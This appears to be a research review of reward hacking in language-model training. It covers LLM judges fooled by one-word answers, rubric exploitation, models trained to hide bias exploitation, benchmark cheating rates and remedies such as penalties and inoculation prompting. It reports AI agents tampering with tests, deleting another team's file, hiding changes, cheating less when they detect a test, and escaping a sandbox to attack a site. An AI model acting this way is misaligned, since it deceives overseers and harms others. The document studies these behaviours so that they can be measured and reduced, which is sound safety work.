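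OpenAI trained its withdrawn GPT-4o update with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The company believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

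In a small trial before the launch, users seemed to like the updated model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concern was mostly about tone, and they did not mention sycophancy. The release tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong.

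The episode is evidence for both views. Broad human judgement caught a fault that the measurements had missed. But the people whose ratings fed the reward enjoyed the flattery, and each user sees only their own conversations. Praise that seems reasonable to the person receiving it can look absurd once posted online. OpenAI has not explained how it converted the ratings into a reward or what the main signal was, so we can't tell from this episode whether users were easier to fool than a reward model.

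### One-word answers that fool a language model

Many developers now use language models as judges. These judges read the whole response, as a person would, but they are not reliably harder to fool with blatant tricks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B was judging whether each response matched a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens as it learned to write little more than "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking these correct.

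The researchers then tested ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. They also measured how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary responses | Trivial strings accepted, average | Trivial strings accepted, worst case |
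|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Agreement with people is a poor guide to how well a judge will hold up in training. GPT-4o and Master-RM-7B agreed with people equally well, but GPT-4o accepted far more of the strings. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people better than a smaller model in the same family did, yet accepted five times as many. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had lower acceptance rates on average, at 6.0% and 12.4%, although Claude accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of problems in one mathematics set.

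Repeating the judgement did not reliably help. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B reason about each response five times and took the majority verdict. On grade-school mathematics, this raised the share of strings it accepted from 87.6% to 95.5%. A vote corrects errors that differ from one attempt to the next, and the judge made the same error each time. Hiding the question from the judge cut the share accepted to zero on those problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

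The researchers built their own repaired judge, Master-RM-7B, by fine-tuning it on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong. None of those sentences matched the test strings, so the judge had learned to reject empty openings in general. The weakness took fairly little work to fix once somebody had noticed it.

People would surely reject "Solution" as an answer to a mathematics problem, so the collapsed run is good evidence that a model imitating human judgement can match its average accuracy but lack its common sense. The run also shows that blatant hacks can arise without a test suite if the grader fails to penalise them.

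### Errors in the judge and gaps in the rubric

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions the risk of infection". The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. The reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes of error in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

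To measure the judge's errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted those that a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all rejected. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the count conservative.

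With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the rejected share of credits that the policy had just learned to get rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Before training, wrong credits made up only 10.3% of all GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the medical criteria.

The hacks became more frequent but not more blatant. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other.

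To find gaps in the rubric, the researchers had the panel compare the original model's answers to medical questions with those of the model trained under the better judge, once using the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

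About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. The policy could get more reward by adding material, which helps explain why its answers became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

This is the best support for the idea that a broad judgement resists hacking better than a list of checks, because both comparisons used the same judges and responses. But the judges were language models, and no policy had been trained against their overall verdicts. A policy trained that way might have learned to fool them too. The result also weakens the link between automated grading and blatant hacks, since training against an automated grader with a checklist produced the padding familiar from RLHF.

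Some researchers are trying to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly hides some criteria at each training step, which gives an automated grader a little of the variation that human raters have. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

### What outsiders can find

Subtle hacks are harder to see and count. Anyone who reads an agent's commands can count deleted tests, but a researcher can't count persuasive wrong answers without knowing the right ones, which are missing for much of what people ask chatbots. The public record of reward hacking therefore probably overstates the share that came from automated checkers. The change in late 2024 may partly have been that models began to hack in ways people could recognise and report.

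Tools that detect planted faults can fail on faults that arise in training. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own trained model.

A model can also hide its reasons for visible behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a Llama model on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to deny doing so. It also exploited five biases left out of the exploitation training. A reader could easily notice the decimals, but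 the model almost never admitted the reason for them under automated questioning. The researchers trained this concealment deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces it.

In real training with rubrics, several of the judge's biases often act together, which makes a subtle hack hard to trace. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a judge so they can tell when a policy begins to exploit one.

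Developers have more access to a model than outsiders do, so they can sometimes detect problems without a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the policy's probability of producing them fell when the rubric was removed. In all four of their main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept rising long after that peak, so it did not show that the panel's scores had stopped improving.

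### Comparisons on the same tasks

Nobody appears to have trained the same model on the same tasks separately against human graders, a reward model and an automated checker, though two of the studies come close in different ways.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained their models again with the true answers as the reward. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. On the question-answering task, this meant replacing a reward model with a program that checks the answer, and the program did better. That program checked exactly what the researchers wanted, so the result shows the value of an accurate checker but not how a checker with gaps would compare. On the programming task, both rewards were automated, and replacing two tests with the full set was enough to remove much of the effect.

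Zhao and colleagues compared language-model judges with a rule-based checker on the same human-labelled answers, without training a policy. The checker was right 67% of the time and GPT-4o 94%. But rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so this one should reject an answer that is only a colon. A more accurate grader can therefore be easier to exploit.

The missing experiment could use the LeetCode problems on which Qwen3-4B learned to replace its test function. Three copies of the model would start from the same weights and train for 200 steps with the same KL penalty. People would grade the first copy's answers, a reward model trained on their verdicts and then frozen would grade the second's, and the program with the loophole would grade the third's. Hidden tests would then measure how often each grader had accepted wrong answers. Raters who did not know how each copy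 was trained would judge how blatant its failures looked, and new reviewers with limited time would try to find them.

Human grading would be slow but possible at this scale. The original run had 51,200 rollouts, and the students in the study by Wen and colleagues took about nine minutes per program. At that pace, grading every rollout would take about 7,680 hours, or 19 weeks of full-time work for ten people. It would cost about $460,000 at the study's top rate of $9 per verdict. Grading R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts at the same pace would take one person roughly 400 years of full-time work.

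If the copy trained on human verdicts solved more of the hidden tests than the copy trained on the program, people were harder to fool. If it failed as often but its programs looked sound, people were fooled less visibly. The copy trained on the reward model would show how much of the raters' resistance remains when a fixed network replaces them. Another copy, graded by people who saw only the test results, would show whether the resistance came from people's broader judgement or from random variation between graders. If that copy also learned to replace the test function, variation between graders would have given little protection when they couldn't see the code.

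## What the later fall in hacking shows about its causes

By late 2026, some of the newest models cheated far less than others in the same tests. If hacking falls when developers change only one factor, that factor must have mattered. But released models differ in many ways at once, so small training experiments that changed one thing at a time give better evidence about the causes of hacking. Even then, a change can reduce hacking without reversing what originally caused it.

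### From under 1% to over 60%

On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave in its tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, and 20 models have one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Nine of the scores are:

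| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

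The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

A model that cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could come from a single scenario. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is also wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to come from one scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25.

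Gray Swan's definition of hacking covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Because these rates include more than test tampering, they are not comparable to METR's figures for o3.

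The tracker is a snapshot, so it shows a fall only where it includes an older and a newer model from the same developer. Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and its successor 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8% and the Gemini 4 models between 8.0% and 19.5%, though these models may differ in size as well as age. However, Rogero concluded in September 2026 that models increasingly cheat on tests. Both findings could be right if a few developers have recently reduced the problem and the rest have not.

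All the models faced the same scenarios, so access during the test cannot explain the spread. Nor can greater ability, since some of the most capable models have the lowest rates. The institute counts alignment training among the techniques that affect cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Developers may have let hacking arise in one stage of training and then trained it away in another, a possibility that the five explanations leave out.

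### More capable models that cheat less

Opus 5.5 suggests that long training alone is not enough to cause hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as an upgrade to Opus 5, with gains in coding, agentic work and scientific reasoning. Højmark and colleagues noted that frontier laboratories are still scaling up reinforcement learning, so Opus 5.5 probably had at least as much of it as Opus 5. Yet Gray Swan measured less than a third as much cheating in Opus 5.5.

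The argument depends mostly on that "probably". A model can also improve through better pretraining or better data, and neither the capability gains nor the Gray Swan scores show how much reinforcement learning each model had. If Opus 5.5 did have more, training length alone cannot explain the rates. It could still have contributed, because longer training might increase hacking while something else reduces it by more, and a developer would see only the net result.

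The scores don't show what that something else was. Developers may have repaired their checkers, sealed their environments, penalised hacks or added alignment training afterwards, and any of these could produce a low score.

Other results suggest that the improvement was fairly specific to hacking. When Anthropic tested its models as agents without the extra safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. Developers also rank differently depending on the fault. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in web pages and documents, although they cheated more than the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. We would expect these differences if each developer had worked on particular faults. They are harder to explain if cheating fell as a side effect of models getting better in general.

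### Taking away the reward

Researchers could compare remedies for reward hacking while leaving open the loophole that let Qwen3-4B replace its own test function. *Steering RL Training* describes two remedies that rely on a monitor to flag hacks. One is a penalty that subtracts as much reward as a correct answer earns. The other, screening, leaves flagged rollouts out of the update, so they have no direct effect on the policy.

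Without a remedy, the rate of hacking on new problems was 79%. With a perfect monitor, which knew the results of the full tests, the penalty reduced the rate to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. All the runs used the same starting model, problems, loophole and 200 training steps, and differed only in how much the policy gained from a hack.

This result favours the checker view more clearly than any comparison between released models. It also shows that an open loophole, a model capable of finding it and enough steps to learn it do not produce hacking unless the hack is rewarded. But the monitor had information about which answers were really correct, so adding it amounted to repairing the checker. Developers seldom have such a monitor, or they would use it as the checker.

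Screening worked slightly less well because the monitor flagged only wrong answers that passed the model's own test function. Correct answers that also replaced the test function still earned rewards, so the model replaced it more often, and the number of full hacks gradually rose too. A developer can therefore keep every successful hack out of the training updates and still reinforce behaviour that leads to hacking.

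Models trained with either remedy also wrote better code than models trained with the loophole closed. The researchers had not expected this, and they wonder whether models try something like the hack even where no loophole exists, and whether discouraging it improves the models' reasoning.

### What an inaccurate monitor leaves behind

Real monitors make mistakes. To see how much that matters, the researchers flipped some of the perfect monitor's verdicts, lowering its accuracy to 90% or 70%. A simple calculation shows why the errors matter. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a flag costs 1, and the monitor is wrong at random with probability f. The average rewards are:

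- a correct answer: 1 − f
- a hack: f
- an honest failure: −f

A hack therefore earns 2f more than an honest failure. This advantage is zero with a perfect monitor, 0.2 at 90% accuracy, 0.6 at 70%, and 1 with no monitor. A correct answer still earns more than a hack at either accuracy, but this doesn't discourage hacking on problems the model cannot solve. In the experiment, the average hack rate was still 15% with the penalty and a 90% accurate monitor, and one of the runs learned to hack.

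Lower accuracy also made the models worse at coding. The penalty curbed hacking better than screening did at the same accuracy, but it harmed coding performance more. A false alarm discourages sound code because GRPO penalises the whole answer.

Accuracy alone does not determine how well a monitor prevents hacking, though. The researchers also used a probe of the model's internal activity as the monitor. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet no run with the probe and the penalty learned to hack, and none produced more than three hacking rollouts. The probe's errors were not random, and it may have picked up early signs of hacking that a check on the finished answer would miss. Egashira and colleagues similarly concluded that how a checker's errors are distributed matters more than how many there are. Monitors are also a kind of checker with gaps, and some of the models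 learned to exploit those gaps.

### Penalties that still let a hack pay

*Countdown-Code* tried milder penalties on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that hacked almost every time after fine-tuning on a few cheating solutions. Although a hack still earned 75%, 50% or 25% of the full reward, depending on the penalty, hacking fell below 20%. Larger penalties worked better. The share of puzzles solved honestly also recovered and kept rising.

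GRPO's arithmetic may explain why a hack worth more than a failure stopped spreading. Suppose one of eight attempts in a group is a hack that earns 0.25. If the other seven fail, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get for full reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. If four of the others solve the puzzle and three fail, the hack's advantage is −0.59. Without the penalty, it would be +0.77.

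A partial penalty should therefore work well on tasks the model can sometimes solve, but hardly at all on tasks it never solves. Qwen2.5-7B could learn to solve most of these puzzles honestly, which helped the penalty work. The same penalty might do little on hard programming problems, where cheating would raise frontier models' reward the most.

Penalties also reduced a different kind of hack. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the model cheated by hard-coding the visible tests' answers instead of rewriting the test file. Among its solutions that passed those tests, a monitor judged 3% to be cheating before any of this training and 38% after training without a penalty. Penalties lowered that to as little as 15%. On harder LeetCode problems, the rate fell from 14% to 3%. So the training had taught the model a broader tendency to cheat, and making test-file rewriting less rewarding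 weakened that tendency too.

The hack was easy to detect here because the model could cheat only by editing a file it should have left alone, and an ordinary file comparison reveals such edits. A file comparison would not reveal flattery or plausible wrong answers.

Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning led to more honest solutions than any of the penalties did. This supports the view that the hacking came from an exploit the model already had, while the penalty results support the view that it came from the checker. In this environment, removing either the prior habit or the reward for hacking stopped most of it.

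MacDiarmid and colleagues also penalised hacking in a comparison run, and the model's scores on misalignment tests did not rise as they had in the main run. An Anthropic study of reward-seeking, published in August 2026, is consistent with this result. According to Faisal, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Developers therefore have a reason to prevent hacking during training even if they could block every exploit after release.

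### Permission to hack

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the prompt and leaves the reward as it is. During training, the developer tells the model that the hack is available and acceptable, then removes that text before release. The idea is that the model learns to hack when someone asks for it, rather than in general.

In *Countdown-Code*, the added text explained that the model could override the checking function so that it always returned True. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time with this text and almost never after it was removed. However, Qwen2.5-7B solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered.

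Forbidding the hack during training gave worse results. Qwen2.5-7B soon stopped hacking, but with the stricter wording it also stopped solving puzzles altogether, and with the milder wording its success rate settled near 40%.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Steering RL Training* found only modest protection for Qwen3-4B, with some loss of coding performance and large differences between runs. In the larger model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained, permission to hack kept the hacking from leading to wider misalignment, which is a different kind of success from reducing the hacking itself.

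The *Countdown-Code* prompt also had the advantage of naming the exact loophole, which developers often can't do. A developer who knows a loophole that well could usually close it instead. For loopholes that nobody has found, the permission has to be more general, and the Qwen3-4B results suggest that general permission is less reliable.

Inoculation is the clearest case of reducing hacking without reversing what caused it. The checker still accepted every hack and gave it full reward. Training was no shorter, and the model had the same access to files and began with the same habits. Anyone who saw only the final hack rate might conclude that the developer had repaired the checker, when the developer had changed a few sentences in the prompt. People could make the same mistake about a low hack rate in a released model.

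### Repairs and sealed environments

Repairing a checker is a more direct test of what caused the hacking. Repairs reduced hacking in both the toy-train puzzles and the LeetCode experiment, which favours the view that checker errors caused it or, where the repair put the tests out of the model's reach, the view that access to them did.

Closing loopholes in an environment after training gives weaker evidence about causes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple hardening lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing task completion. Those figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. This shows that most of the exploits depended on openings a developer could easily close. Hardening did not change the models, however, so a low exploit rate afterwards doesn't show whether a model would still cheat if it had the opportunity.

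On the same benchmark, models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. The benchmark's researchers suggest that post-training suppresses hacking only while the model can find an honest solution. That fits how partial penalties work, since they discourage a hack only when some other attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, so a model could do well on them and still cheat when it gets stuck.

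### Low rates that depend on the test

A model's measured rate of cheating can also depend on whether it identifies the task as a test. In a test from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when told that it was taking part in a benchmark. If it can detect a test without being told, its 4.1% rate in Gray Swan's scenarios may be lower than its rate in real work. Gray Swan keeps its tasks out of training data by keeping them private. This prevents models from memorising the tasks, but a model could still detect that it is being tested.

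DeepSeek v4 Pro showed a related sensitivity in experiments from August 2026. In one task, the model had to make a charting program draw in under 150 milliseconds without changing the charts, and to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. Project documents mentioned that the automatic test of speed and appearance was temporarily unavailable. In one attempt, the model noted this several times and at first declined to exploit it. It eventually submitted a faster version with visibly different charts and didn't mention the difference in its description of the change.

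This particular behaviour was rare, occurring in 2 of 77 attempts. But the researchers found that the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and partial credit all affected whether it took shortcuts. They claim only that such beliefs can drive cheating, not that they account for most of it. A crude habit would not respond to these beliefs, so training had apparently produced cheating that depends on the chance of getting caught. Tests under close supervision would underestimate it.

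Instructions can also reduce cheating without retraining. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the harshest warning, although it rose for four models. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test. By contrast, METR found that o3 kept hacking in most runs regardless of its instructions. Newer models may obey such instructions better, but the tasks were also very different.

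Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some presented forbidden actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

A low hacking rate for a single agent also does not mean that a group will have a low rate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

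In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how reward hacking spreads between agents, using 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The effect persisted on a new problem with no record of teammates' work, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

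The models were not trained between these conditions, so they must already have been able to cheat before they saw the example. Whatever their developers did to make cheating rare had not removed that ability, and a single example was enough to bring the cheating back in many agents. An OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, accepted that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment, but maintained that Astra is in a real sense more aligned than Sol.
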